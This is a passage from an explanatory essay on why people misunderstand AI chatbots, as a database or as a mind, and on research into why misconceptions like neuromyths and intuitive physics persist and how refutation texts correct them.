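Kang and colleagues also found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, thought the AI was more likely to be conscious (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). This counts against the idea that people see minds in chatbots only because they don't know how chatbots work. But it doesn't show that familiarity causes the belief, because people who already find chatbots lifelike may use them more.

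Loneliness may be another source. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who wanted more social contact attributed more human mental qualities to a chatbot they talked to for 21 days. The researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot but not to a desire for contact, so this too is a correlation. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) avoids this problem by using language models to simulate users with assigned traits. Nine of the thirteen traits made the simulated users see more of a mind in the assistant, usually early in the conversation, though real people may behave differently.

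None of these studies provides evidence on whether any AI has experiences, which is disputed. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes what a system is from why people think it is conscious, because the cues that persuade people may not indicate actual consciousness. The error discussed here is inferring a mind from fluent speech alone. Engineers can make it too. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts how a Google engineer announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss its emotions and to be aware of itself. Google rejected the claim.

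### News, fiction and marketing

Descriptions of chatbots can also make people see more of a mind in them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports a November 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and primer on how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

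Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The table compares the people who saw the companion video with everyone else, including those who saw no video.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
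| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so people were drawing their own conclusions. A second experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025 had the same result. Ratings from people who saw the machine and tool videos were about the same as those from people who saw no video.

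Because participants were randomly assigned, the companion video must have caused the difference. But even those who watched it rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% who called a chatbot conscious after a four-minute conversation. The samples differed, and the Americans in the ten-country study were among those who found the chatbot less humanlike. Still, the contrast suggests that the share of people who "believe in" AI minds depends heavily on how researchers ask.

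To test whether the videos changed behaviour, the second experiment also had participants answer eight factual questions with the help of prewritten replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. They agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make people warier of self-contradictory replies. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% for all participants. Among those who saw the companion video, participants who worked through Theta's replies before rating the models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated the models first (5.41 against 5.83). Six of the eight replies were wrong or self-contradictory, so Theta's errors may have weakened the video's effect.

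The videos were not real advertisements, and the researchers measured their effects right away. The results show that such messages can change beliefs, but they don't show how much of what the public believes comes from them.

Journalists have used human terms for computers since the first machines appeared. In February 1946 engineers in Philadelphia presented ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator built for the US Army. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and found headlines that called the machine an electronic brain, a wizard and a mathematical Frankenstein. In November 1946 *The Times* of London ran the headline "An Electronic Brain". The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had worked with ENIAC, wrote to the paper to object. It printed his letter under a headline that called the phrase misleading, but newspapers kept using the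 phrase.

Martin concludes that these headlines shaped public ideas about computers for decades. That may be true, but her evidence is the headlines, and she didn't measure what readers believed. Companies did think the public took the phrase seriously. According to Penn State, the business-machine industry ran a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the humanlike image of the computer as an electronic brain that would destroy jobs.

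Some of these exaggerated claims came from researchers as well as the press. On 13 July 1958 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" about the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at Cornell University. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the machine as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors that sorted images. Rosenblatt exaggerated more than the headline did. He said at the time that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence", as quoted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. Critics may also have spread such claims, since *Imagining the Thinking Machine* argues that the controversy helped AI win attention from scientists and the public.

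Lin, whose list of six misconceptions grew out of folk theories about AI, cites studies showing that computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human-like terms, and that news reports about those papers amplify these descriptions. Other studies he cites found that news reports emphasised danger more and used more human-like language after the release of ChatGPT.

The public's metaphors moved in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues scored each of theirs for human-likeness with a language model, which estimated how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI", compared with "it":

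*A* = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

A metaphor counts as human-like if it scores above zero. "AI is a teacher" does, because "he is a teacher" is far more likely than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer or search engine became less common.

The score reflects whether someone mentioned a person, not whether they believe AI has a mind. One respondent compared AI to a librarian who can recite information about every book on the shelves, which is a human-like metaphor for a database. The rise also coincided with the release of several major models and a rapid increase in the use of AI assistants, so the trend can't show whether news stories, products or people's own conversations caused it.

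The evidence on fiction is even weaker. Robots, some with a mention of *The Terminator*, made up 8% of the metaphors, and that share grew. This matches what Pew found when it asked what AI brings to mind. People clearly know the films, but these findings don't show whether the films changed what they believe about ChatGPT.

### Experts' slogans

Some of the simplest explanations come from experts. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Lin describes the phrase as shorthand for a broad critique, which covered the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harm that convincing synthetic text could do. The claim that a model stitches together linguistic forms without reference to meaning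 was only one part of it.

People then began to use the phrase without reference to the paper, as a complete account of what language models are and often as a reason not to take them seriously. Lin sees the same pattern in two other slogans. The comparison of ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG" of the web was about compression, which discards detail to make an image file smaller. "Bullshit generators" used a philosopher's technical sense of "bullshit", which means speaking without caring whether what you say is true. Each slogan describes a real feature of the models but becomes a folk theory when people treat that feature as a full account of them.

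Bahr, who himself studies misconceptions, gives an example of the later use when he dismisses leading chatbots as stochastic parrots. Lin also finds traces of this attitude in publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", which he reads as treating them as mere word generators. This reading seems harsh, because the association warns only that models can produce such text, which is true. Lin has a better case against the statement, in the rules of both the association and the publisher SAGE, that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", which treats a hard question as settled. There is no evidence that either publisher took its wording from the slogans.

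It is also unclear how far the idea of AI as a stochastic parrot has spread beyond people who work with computers. In the 2023 interviews, everyone whose explanation of ChatGPT resembled it had a technical background. A few of Cheng's respondents gave similar answers, including one who wrote that AI predicts the next word and understands nothing, but none of the 20 most common kinds of metaphor was a parrot or an autocomplete. No one seems to have run an experiment in which some people read the slogan and others don't. The case that the slogan leads people to underestimate AI therefore rests on the history of the phrase and a few examples.

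### The database and the mind

Familiar search technology best explains the database belief. Users make the comparison unprompted, and it predicts the particular mistake they make. Using a chatbot more would do little to correct that mistake, because nothing on the screen shows that the program is composing a reply instead of fetching one. That would account for the Searchlight finding that regular users did no better than other people. News coverage of thinking machines is a poor explanation, because a reader who took "electronic brain" literally would expect a chatbot to think up its answers. Such coverage may do more to explain why some people in Battiston's survey thought that AI copies the human brain. Experts' slogans can't explain the database belief either, since anyone who has absorbed "just autocomplete" knows that the program is predicting words.

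Conversation with AI and messages about companionship are the best-supported causes of the belief that AI has a mind, although experiments so far have moved people's ratings by only a fraction of a point. Press coverage and fiction probably prepared people for the idea, but some users of the early chatbot ELIZA, which was not marketed, were also hard to convince that it was not a person.

The results from South Korea suggest how one product can give rise to both beliefs. Every participant rated all 99 passages, and many saw less consciousness where the AI displayed knowledge and more where it talked about itself and its feelings. The same person could well see a chatbot as a library when asking it about tax law and as a friend when telling it about a divorce.

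## Why do misconceptions survive teaching?

Teachers have been trying, often without success, to correct false beliefs about physics and the brain for much longer than false beliefs about AI. Many teachers themselves believe neuromyths, which are false beliefs about the brain.

Dekker and colleagues surveyed 242 teachers, 137 from the Dorset region of England and 105 from around Amsterdam. Schools forwarded an email about a study of the brain and learning, so most of those who replied liked the subject. The teachers marked 32 statements as correct or incorrect, or chose "do not know". Fifteen of the statements concerned neuromyths and 17 tested general knowledge of the brain.

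The British and Dutch teachers got about 70% of the general statements right, but they believed 49% of the myths. In both countries, more than 90% thought pupils learn better when teaching matches their learning style. More than 80% believed that short coordination exercises help the two halves of the brain work together, the idea behind a commercial programme called Brain Gym. The programme can't be the only source of that belief, because 82% of the British teachers had come across it at school but only 8% of the Dutch teachers had.

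The 49% average in the British and Dutch results is probably too low, because three of the 15 statements, including one that learners prefer to receive information in particular ways, are true. Leaving those three out raises the average to about 57%. Ferrero, Garaizar and Vadillo (2016) moved them to the general knowledge section when they gave the questionnaire to 284 Spanish teachers.

The teachers who knew more about the brain believed slightly more of the myths, although the researchers had expected knowledge to reduce belief. Those who scored 10 points higher on general knowledge of the brain believed 2.4 percentage points more of the myths, or about a third of one extra myth. All eight factors in the analysis together explained only 9% of the variation in belief.

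Dekker and colleagues suggest that experienced teachers have come across a lot of information about the brain, both right and wrong, and can't tell which is which. Ferrero and colleagues found the same pattern in Spain and offer a simpler explanation, that some people tend to agree with statements. In their questionnaire, 15 of the 19 general statements were true and all 12 myths were false. A teacher who marked everything as correct would have scored 79% on general knowledge, above the average of 62%, and been counted as believing every myth.

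### Do other surveys agree?

Later surveys agree about how common neuromyths are. Torrijos-Muelas, González-Víllora and Bodoque-Osma (2021), in *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings*, reviewed 24 surveys of teachers and trainees from 2012 to 2020. Rousseau (2021), in *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, reports that on average 52.1% of educators believed the myths, with no sign of a decline over the period. Individual surveys ranged from 27.3% to 84.5%.

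The link with knowledge is less consistent. Rousseau finds that working teachers who know more about the brain tend to believe more myths, while trainees who know more tend to believe fewer. The trainees include the 573 Greek education students surveyed by Papadatou-Pastou, Haliou and Vlachos (2017), in *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece*. *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy* (2026), a survey of 142 educators in Chilean special schools, found no overall link.

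*Prevalence of educational myths among Ecuadorian teachers* (2025) reports that, among 2,193 teachers, those who knew more about the brain believed more neuromyths but fewer myths about teaching methods. A habit of agreeing with survey statements is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have raised both scores, provided that the survey worded both kinds of myth as claims to agree with.

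Courses seem to add knowledge without removing myths. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* reports that trainees learned more about the brain but believed as many neuromyths as before, even though their textbook debunked two of them. In *Dispelling the Myth*, a large American study by Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), educators who had taken several neuroscience courses believed only 1.3 fewer myths out of seven than those who had taken none. Lessons that directly refute a myth reduce belief in it more, at least for a while.

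*Pre-service Science Teachers' Neuroscience Literacy* compared 550 German trainee biology teachers at three stages of training. Those further along knew somewhat more, but belief in myths about the brain was about the same at every stage. One myth, that a genetically fixed number of brain cells limits how much a person can learn, was more common among graduate trainees (64%) than among first-year students (33%). The study surveyed different people at each stage, so it can't show how any one trainee changed.

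It does show that people can hold a correct idea and a conflicting one at the same time. About 95% of the trainees agreed with correct statements, for example that learning depends on changes in the connections between brain cells. Yet 85% also agreed that the brain works like a hard drive, storing information in specific locations. Many people similarly imagine a database inside a chatbot, but in both cases learning involves changing the strengths of connections.

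Neuromyths may also survive because believing them has so few consequences. Rousseau cites a study in which award-winning teachers believed nearly as many neuromyths as other teachers did. If a false belief about the brain doesn't make a teacher's lessons noticeably worse, nothing in the classroom will show that it's false.

### What keeps a thrown ball moving?

Conceptual change is learning that requires people to replace or reorganise an existing idea, rather than only add a fact to what they already know. In a well-studied example from school physics, people are asked what forces act on a ball thrown straight up after it leaves the hand. Many say that the force of the throw is still in the ball, pushing it upwards, and that this force runs out at the top.

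According to physics, the only force on the ball, apart from a little air resistance, is gravity. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration (*F* = *ma*), so a constant force changes the ball's speed at a constant rate. If it leaves the hand at speed *v*₀, its upward speed after *t* seconds is

*v* = *v*₀ − *gt*,

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second per second. A ball thrown at 10 metres per second therefore stops rising after about one second. At that moment its speed is zero, but the downward force on a 150-gram ball is still about 1.5 newtons, the same as on the way up and on the way down. The ball needs no upward force to keep rising. A student can use these equations correctly in an exam and still believe that the throw is somehow inside the ball.

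In 1982 Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, set out four conditions for giving up a belief such as "motion needs a force". The student must be dissatisfied with the old idea, and must find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful. A spacecraft that coasts for years with its engines off might make the student dissatisfied, because under the old idea it should have stopped. To find the new idea intelligible, the student has to understand what it would mean for motion to need no force. To find it plausible, they have to reconcile it with shopping trolleys, which friction stops when people stop pushing them. The new idea is fruitful if it also explains other things, such as why satellites stay in orbit.

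Dissatisfaction is hard to produce. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* lists seven ways in which students and scientists respond to evidence that contradicts their theory, and only one is to change theories. People can also ignore the evidence, reject it, call it irrelevant, put it aside for later, reinterpret it, or make a minor adjustment to the theory. A student shown the spacecraft might decide that space is different.

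The psychologist Michelene Chi has a different explanation, in which some misconceptions come from putting a concept in the wrong category. For example, people treat force as a substance that an object can contain, pass on and use up. In physics, force is an interaction between two things, such as a ball and the Earth, so it can't be stored in either. More facts about force won't help a student who takes them all to be facts about a substance. The student first needs to learn about interactions as a category, and then to reclassify force as one.

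According to Chi (2013), how teachers should correct a misconception depends on the scale at which it conflicts with the correct account. A single false statement may need only a correction. Other errors concern whole systems, and Chi gives the circulatory system as an example. A pupil may know that the heart pumps blood and that blood returns to it, but still have the wrong overall picture, thinking that blood travels in a single loop without a separate trip to the lungs.

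### Are intuitions a theory or a pile of pieces?

Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) argue that people's everyday understanding of physics forms a fairly coherent explanatory framework, built on experience and culture. One of its assumptions might be that objects are naturally at rest, so motion always needs a cause. When a student with this framework learns about gravity, they may combine it with a force they think the ball keeps from the throw, and conclude that the two forces balance at the top of the ball's path. Vosniadou and Skopeliti call such hybrids "synthetic conceptions". This one uses scientific words but is wrong, since balanced forces would leave the ball hanging in the air. On this account, learning science is slow because the underlying assumptions have to change too.

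Andrea diSessa, an education researcher who trained as a physicist, thinks intuitions are much more fragmented. People learn many small expectations from experience, such as that more effort gives more result, or that effects die away like the sound of a bell. They build an answer on the spot from whichever of these the question brings to mind. For a ball thrown upward, "dying away" might suggest that the force of the throw fades as the ball rises, while "balancing" might suggest equal forces at the top. Changing the object or the diagram in the question might change the answer.

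The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, and *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* (Özdemir and Clark, 2007) warns against caricaturing either one. Those who see intuitions as theories don't claim that children test hypotheses like scientists, and those who see them as pieces don't think the pieces combine at random. But the two sides make different predictions. If a student's intuitions form a theory, the student should use the same idea of force in many situations, whereas if they are pieces, small changes in the question should change the student's answer.

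Researchers disagree about whether children's ideas about force are consistent. Vosniadou and a colleague reported that most of the Greek children they interviewed used a consistent meaning of force across a series of drawings. When diSessa and his colleagues ran a similar study with American students, they found much less consistency. Part of the dispute is about what should count as consistent, so another interview study is unlikely to settle it.

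These views lead to different ways of teaching. Posner's group would have a teacher confront students with something their idea can't explain. Chi would first teach them what kind of thing a force is. Vosniadou would have the teacher expect hybrids and work on the assumptions behind them. diSessa sees no single wrong theory to attack, and treats "dying away" as a good intuition about friction that the student has misapplied.

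### Old ideas beside new ones

All four accounts are about how people acquire a new idea, not what happens to the old one afterwards. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 American students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Science and everyday intuition agreed on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflicted on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". One false statement, "A moving bullet loses force", contains the same mistake as the thrown-ball example.

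The students did worse on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, from fractions to evolution. On the mechanics of moving objects, they got 78% of the ordinary statements right but only 50% of the conflicting ones, no better than chance. They were also slower, averaging 3.8 seconds instead of 3.3. The speed gap remained in most subjects when the researchers counted only correct answers, so even students who knew the science seemed to hesitate.

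A larger version with 150 students, published in 2012, had a similar result. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* gives two replies to the objection that students may have learned the counterintuitive facts less well and so take longer to recall them. The students with the best scores were especially slow on the conflicting statements, whereas better learning should have made them faster. In another study, university biology professors took longer to classify plants as living than to classify moving objects as non-living.

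The evidence from professors is weaker than it looks. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else. They therefore tried to change how people thought, by giving 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter. The students judged statements about both topics before and after the tutorial. The tutorial on matter explained, for example, that vapours are matter although people can't see them, and that lightning is not matter although people can see it.

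After a tutorial, students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap in accuracy between these and ordinary statements fell from 10 points to 4. But the tutorial did not reduce the extra time students needed to judge counterintuitive statements. They became faster at everything with practice, and the extra time shrank slightly, by the same amount in the topic they had studied and in the one they hadn't. Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people choose the scientific answer but doesn't stop the intuitive one from coming to mind. They tested the students straight after the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether years of study would remove the delay.

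Evidence from Alzheimer's disease suggests that early misconceptions can survive for decades. According to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, people with the disease define life by movement and make the same mistakes as preschool children about what is alive, even with plenty of time to answer. They had presumably learned otherwise at school. Shtulman, quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, says scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

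An old idea may survive partly because it remains useful. Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* notes that "closer means warmer" works well near a stove or a campfire, and it would be foolish to unlearn that rule. Potvin (2017) proposes in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* that teachers "stop the war on misconceptions" and pay more attention to whether learning lasts. If he is right, a good lesson on the seasons would teach pupils when "closer means warmer" does not apply.

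*Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* describes three ways a person can hold two explanations at once, with examples from research on beliefs about AIDS. People may use each explanation for a different part of the problem, mention both without connecting them, or combine them into one account, as in "A witch can put you in the way of viruses and germs".

### The feeling of understanding

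A person who doesn't notice a gap in their understanding has little reason to fill it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip or a cylinder lock, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. When people rated their understanding again, their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them how little they knew.

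The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. People can usually tell whether they know the capital of a country, because they either remember a name or don't. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete, and knowing the top layer of it feels much like knowing all of it. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion strongest for things with visible working parts. Someone who can see the teeth of a zip may think they understand how it works.

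The illusion makes Posner's first condition harder to meet, because people who feel they understand something are unlikely to be dissatisfied with their idea of it. It isn't itself a misconception, since a person may overestimate the depth of an explanation that is correct.

### What would this mean for AI?

These researchers were writing about school science and everyday objects, so their accounts only offer predictions about AI. They may also fit fewer people's ideas about AI, because children watch things fall from infancy, while the public has had ChatGPT only since late 2022. If many of the 45% who chose the database answer were guessing, a clear sentence might be enough to correct them. But the guess comes from older habits of thought, since people have long expected a machine to have stored whatever it tells them and anything that talks to have a mind.

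Posner's account implies that ordinary mistakes won't dislodge the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database, because anyone who holds it can blame a wrong answer on a wrong entry. To doubt it, they would need to see an error that a database is unlikely to make, such as two different answers to the same question. Searchlight's finding that regular chatbot users did no better than others fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because Searchlight didn't ask people what errors they had seen.

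**Telling people what a chatbot isn't may lead them to another wrong idea.** On Chi's account, people need a category for a chatbot, and few know of any machine that composes answers from learned patterns. Someone who stops thinking of a chatbot as a library may start thinking of it as a person, the other familiar source of answers. Cheng and colleagues found that the public's metaphors for AI shifted from search engines towards friends and assistants, but nobody had told the people they surveyed that the library idea was wrong, so the survey doesn't show that correction caused the shift.

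**New explanations will produce hybrids of old and new beliefs.** A person with Vosniadou's kind of framework might hear that a chatbot predicts words and conclude that it predicts which stored answer the user wants. They could then still pick the right option in a poll. To detect the hybrid, a researcher would have to ask for an explanation, or ask whether a chatbot could cite a book that doesn't exist. Neither the Searchlight question nor the one by Battiston and colleagues tested for this.

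If diSessa is right, the same person should describe a chatbot differently depending on what it has just done. Kang and colleagues came closest to testing this in a South Korean study, but they asked participants to rate how conscious the AI seemed in different passages, not to explain how it worked.

**People who can recite "it predicts words" may still treat the chatbot as an authority.** Evidence that old ideas can persist alongside new ones suggests this, particularly for people in a hurry. The experiment with the invented chatbot Theta partly tested it. A video explaining how language models work barely changed how much people agreed with Theta. That doesn't show that an old idea was the reason, because they may have had no better source for the answers.

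A more direct test would copy Shtulman and Young's method. Researchers could time people as they judge "Chatbots write text" and "Chatbots store their answers", before and after a short lesson. If people became more accurate but still hesitated over the second statement, the idea of a database would still be coming to mind.

People who say they know how chatbots work will probably rate their understanding lower after trying to describe each step from question to reply. The drop might be smaller than it is for a zip, because seeing an object's parts can make people think they understand it, and a chatbot has no visible parts. But a phrase like "it's just autocomplete" could give people the same false sense that they fully understand.

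**General lessons about AI may leave particular misconceptions in place.** This happened in the neuromyth courses, and classroom studies can test directly whether it also happens with AI. Their quizzes will need a fair mix of true and false statements. If most statements were true, students could score well by agreeing with everything, as respondents could on the Spanish questionnaire.

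## What corrects a misconception, and how long does it last?

General courses about the brain leave most neuromyths in place, so some researchers have tried to correct the myths one by one. Their main tool is the refutation text, a short passage whose writer states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. Here is an example about learning styles:

Pupils don't learn better when the teaching matches their learning style, although many people believe that a "visual learner" should get pictures and an "auditory learner" should get talk. Pupils do have preferences, but in experiments they have learned no more when the teaching matched them. The topic is a better guide to which format to use. A map helps almost everyone see where Chile is, and a recording helps almost everyone pronounce a French word.

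A plain text would leave out the first two sentences and give the same facts. A teacher could read it, agree with all of it and keep sorting her pupils into visual and auditory learners, because nothing made her notice that the facts conflict with what she does.

Kendeou and O'Brien have a theory about why the first two sentences help. *Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?*, a study of German student teachers, breaks it into five steps. The teacher reads the new information, which reminds her of what she already believes, and perhaps of particular pupils. Because the writer has named her belief, she has the old idea and its replacement in mind together and can see that they conflict. She then connects the new account to other things she knows. The next time someone mentions visual learners, both ideas compete to come to mind, and the new one wins if she has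 connected it well enough.

The theory assumes that the old idea stays in memory, which fits the evidence that students who know the scientific answer still hesitate over the intuitive one. The theory also implies that a correction can fade if people stop using the new idea.

One experiment supports the claim that connections matter. According to *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts*, students who read a refutation text about energy remembered no more of it than others did of a plain text, but they drew more inferences while reading and did better on a later test of learning.

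### Do refutation texts beat plain facts?

The 168 participants in the German study all believed that being "left-brained" or "right-brained" helps explain how people learn. Each read one of two nearly identical passages of about 180 words. The refutation version opened by calling the belief a common but incorrect assumption, while the other opened with two neutral sentences. People who read the refutation were more likely to change their minds. It made no difference whether the researchers had asked them to imagine reading for a course or scrolling through social media for entertainment, though imagined scrolling may not distract people the way real scrolling does.

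The order in which people read false and accurate information can also matter. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment in which 152 students read a false article about the dangers of fluoride in drinking water and an accurate one. Students who read the false article first and then a plain account of the facts did worst. Those who read a refutation, either before or after the false article, held fewer misconceptions.

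Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. They expressed each result as a standardised difference,

*g* = (*M*ᵣ − *M*ₚ) / *s*,

where *M*ᵣ is the average score of people who read a refutation text, *M*ₚ is the average score of those who read a plain one, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. (They also made a small adjustment for studies with few participants.) The average was 0.37 for correct beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of people who read the plain version, where 50% would mean no advantage. An earlier pooled analysis of 33 studies found an effect of similar size.

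The effect varies a lot between studies. The true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26, so in some settings a refutation text may do nothing or be worse than a plain one. Danielson and colleagues examined 26 features of the studies, including the topic, the length of the text and the readers' education, and none explained the variation. They take this as a sign that refutation works almost anywhere, but it could equally mean that nobody has yet measured the feature that matters, or that there were too few studies of some kinds. For instance, most participants were college students.

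Refutation's advantage over plain text did not shrink when researchers tested people later, but readers of both could be drifting back to their old beliefs at the same speed. Refutation also did not reliably change people's attitudes or emotions, although only seven studies measured these.

### When the readers are teachers

Teachers have more at stake in a neuromyth than most students do, because they may have built lessons on it. *The effectiveness of refutation texts to correct misconceptions among educators* (Ferrero, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with working teachers in Spain.

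In the first study, 45 teachers rated 36 statements about education, half of them misconceptions, on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Forty-five days later, each teacher read six texts of roughly 150 to 180 words, each refuting a different misconception, and rated all the statements again. Three other misconceptions had no text and served as a comparison. Belief fell for all nine, but more for the six that the texts refuted.

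Half of the refutation texts also explained that the misconception had come from a poor source. This did not make them more effective, even though earlier studies suggested that people give up a false claim more readily when they distrust its source. Experienced teachers were no harder to persuade than new ones. Belief ratings fell most for strongly held misconceptions, which the researchers had not expected. One possible reason is that teachers already doubted the others, so those ratings had little room to fall.

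The second experiment repeated the first with 35 teachers and added two measures. After reading the texts, the teachers rated how likely they were to use 18 classroom practices, nine of them based on the misconceptions in the experiment. Thirty days later they answered all the questions again. As before, the texts reduced belief in the misconceptions at first. But after 30 days belief had risen almost to its starting level, and the difference between refuted and unrefuted misconceptions was no longer statistically significant.

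The teachers' plans did not improve. Both straight after reading and a month later, the teachers were more willing to use practices based on the misconceptions they had read refutations of than practices based on the other misconceptions. Ferrero and colleagues call this a small backfire effect. Rousseau objects that Ferrero's team had not asked about plans before the teachers read anything, so nobody knows whether willingness rose. When Ferrero's team repeated the study with student teachers and did ask beforehand, willingness fell after the reading and then returned nearly to where it had started.

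With only 35 teachers, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect. It compared the text with no text, rather than with one that only stated the facts, so it can't show whether naming the misconception helped. The initial fall is also open to doubt. People who have just read that a statement is a myth can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some may give it out of politeness. Rousseau notes that this alone could produce a fall followed by a rebound, with little change in what teachers believed at any point.

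### How long do corrections last?

Readers in another study kept more of what they learned. In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller (2025) had 95 American undergraduates judge six common misconceptions about science. Each student then read refutation texts about three of them and plain texts about the other three. The table shows the percentage of judgements that endorsed the misconception.

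| Type of text | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Plain | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, refutation was still 16 points ahead of plain text because it had produced a larger initial change. Both groups of judgements kept about four-fifths of their improvement, 32 of 40 points after refutation and 21 of 26 after plain text. Better retention would probably need something other than refutation, and Mason and Geller suggest repeating the correction.

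They also asked students how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Surprise, but not confusion, predicted who would change their minds, and students found the refutation texts more surprising. The researchers estimate that surprise accounts for a little under a fifth of refutation's immediate advantage and about an eighth of its advantage two weeks later. They didn't vary surprise directly, so it may be a sign that a reader has noticed the conflict rather than the cause of the change.

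Rousseau's 2021 review describes corrections that lasted much longer. In one introductory psychology course, lecturers named several misconceptions, refuted them and followed up with reading and discussion. Students still held fewer of those misconceptions two years later. In a similar study with student teachers, gains from refutation lectures lasted six months, while those from ordinary lectures did not. Both corrections were part of a course in which students spent time on each topic, while the Spanish teachers read each text once.

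That may not be the whole explanation, because some brief corrections have lasted too. In another experiment that Rousseau reviews, the sentence "This statement is false" worked as well as a full explanation, and its effect lasted at least a month. By contrast, in *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning* (Lithander, Geraci and colleagues, 2024), students did equally well with or without an explanation after a week, but after a month those who had read an explanation did better. Being told the right answer may be enough for a while, and knowing the reason may help people work out the answer again once they have forgotten the text.

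Working teachers don't always go back to their old beliefs either. *Tenacious educational neuromyths* (2022) reports that a cheap, simple training session reduced their belief in neuromyths over the long term. The evidence on how long corrections last is therefore mixed. The studies differ in their readers, myths, format and delay, and nobody can yet say which difference matters.

### Does training in neuroscience protect people?

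Teachers who know enough about the brain might see through neuromyths without needing refutations. Ferreira and Rodríguez (2022), in *Effect of a Science of Learning Course on Beliefs in Neuromyths*, tested this over a year in Chile. Forty-three student teachers took a course on child development, psychology and the brain, with about 85 hours of class over two 16-week terms, and another 46 did not. Both groups answered a questionnaire at the start, middle and end of the year, the same one Dekker's team had used with British and Dutch teachers.

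Knowledge of the brain had improved by the middle of the year, but belief in the myths fell only in the second term. The table shows the percentage of each group that believed some of the myths.

| Myth | Course, March | Course, November | No course, March | No course, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating surroundings improve preschoolers' brains | 92 | 46 | 97 | 100 |
| Matching learning styles improves learning | 100 | 70 | 86 | 86 |
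| We use only 10% of our brains | 48 | 24 | 56 | 66 |
| Being left- or right-brained explains differences between learners | 96 | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| Coordination exercises integrate the two halves of the brain | 98 | 90 | 100 | 94 |
| Average of all 15 items | 61.8 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 60.8 |

The student teachers who took the course went from an average of about nine wrong answers out of 15 to between seven and eight. At the end of the year, taking the course explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. Still, a 30-point gain on learning styles is not trivial for a course that did not set out to correct that myth. The last survey took place two weeks after the final class, so it can't show whether the gain lasted. The researchers also did not assign people to the groups at random.

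The course seems to have helped most where it came close to refuting a myth. Students read in their textbook that scientists "once thought" early childhood was a critical period for learning language, and belief in critical periods fell from 41% to 24%. Other myths probably need a fuller explanation. To see why "left-brained" learners don't exist, a student has to accept that some abilities do depend more on one half of the brain, but that this doesn't sort people into types.

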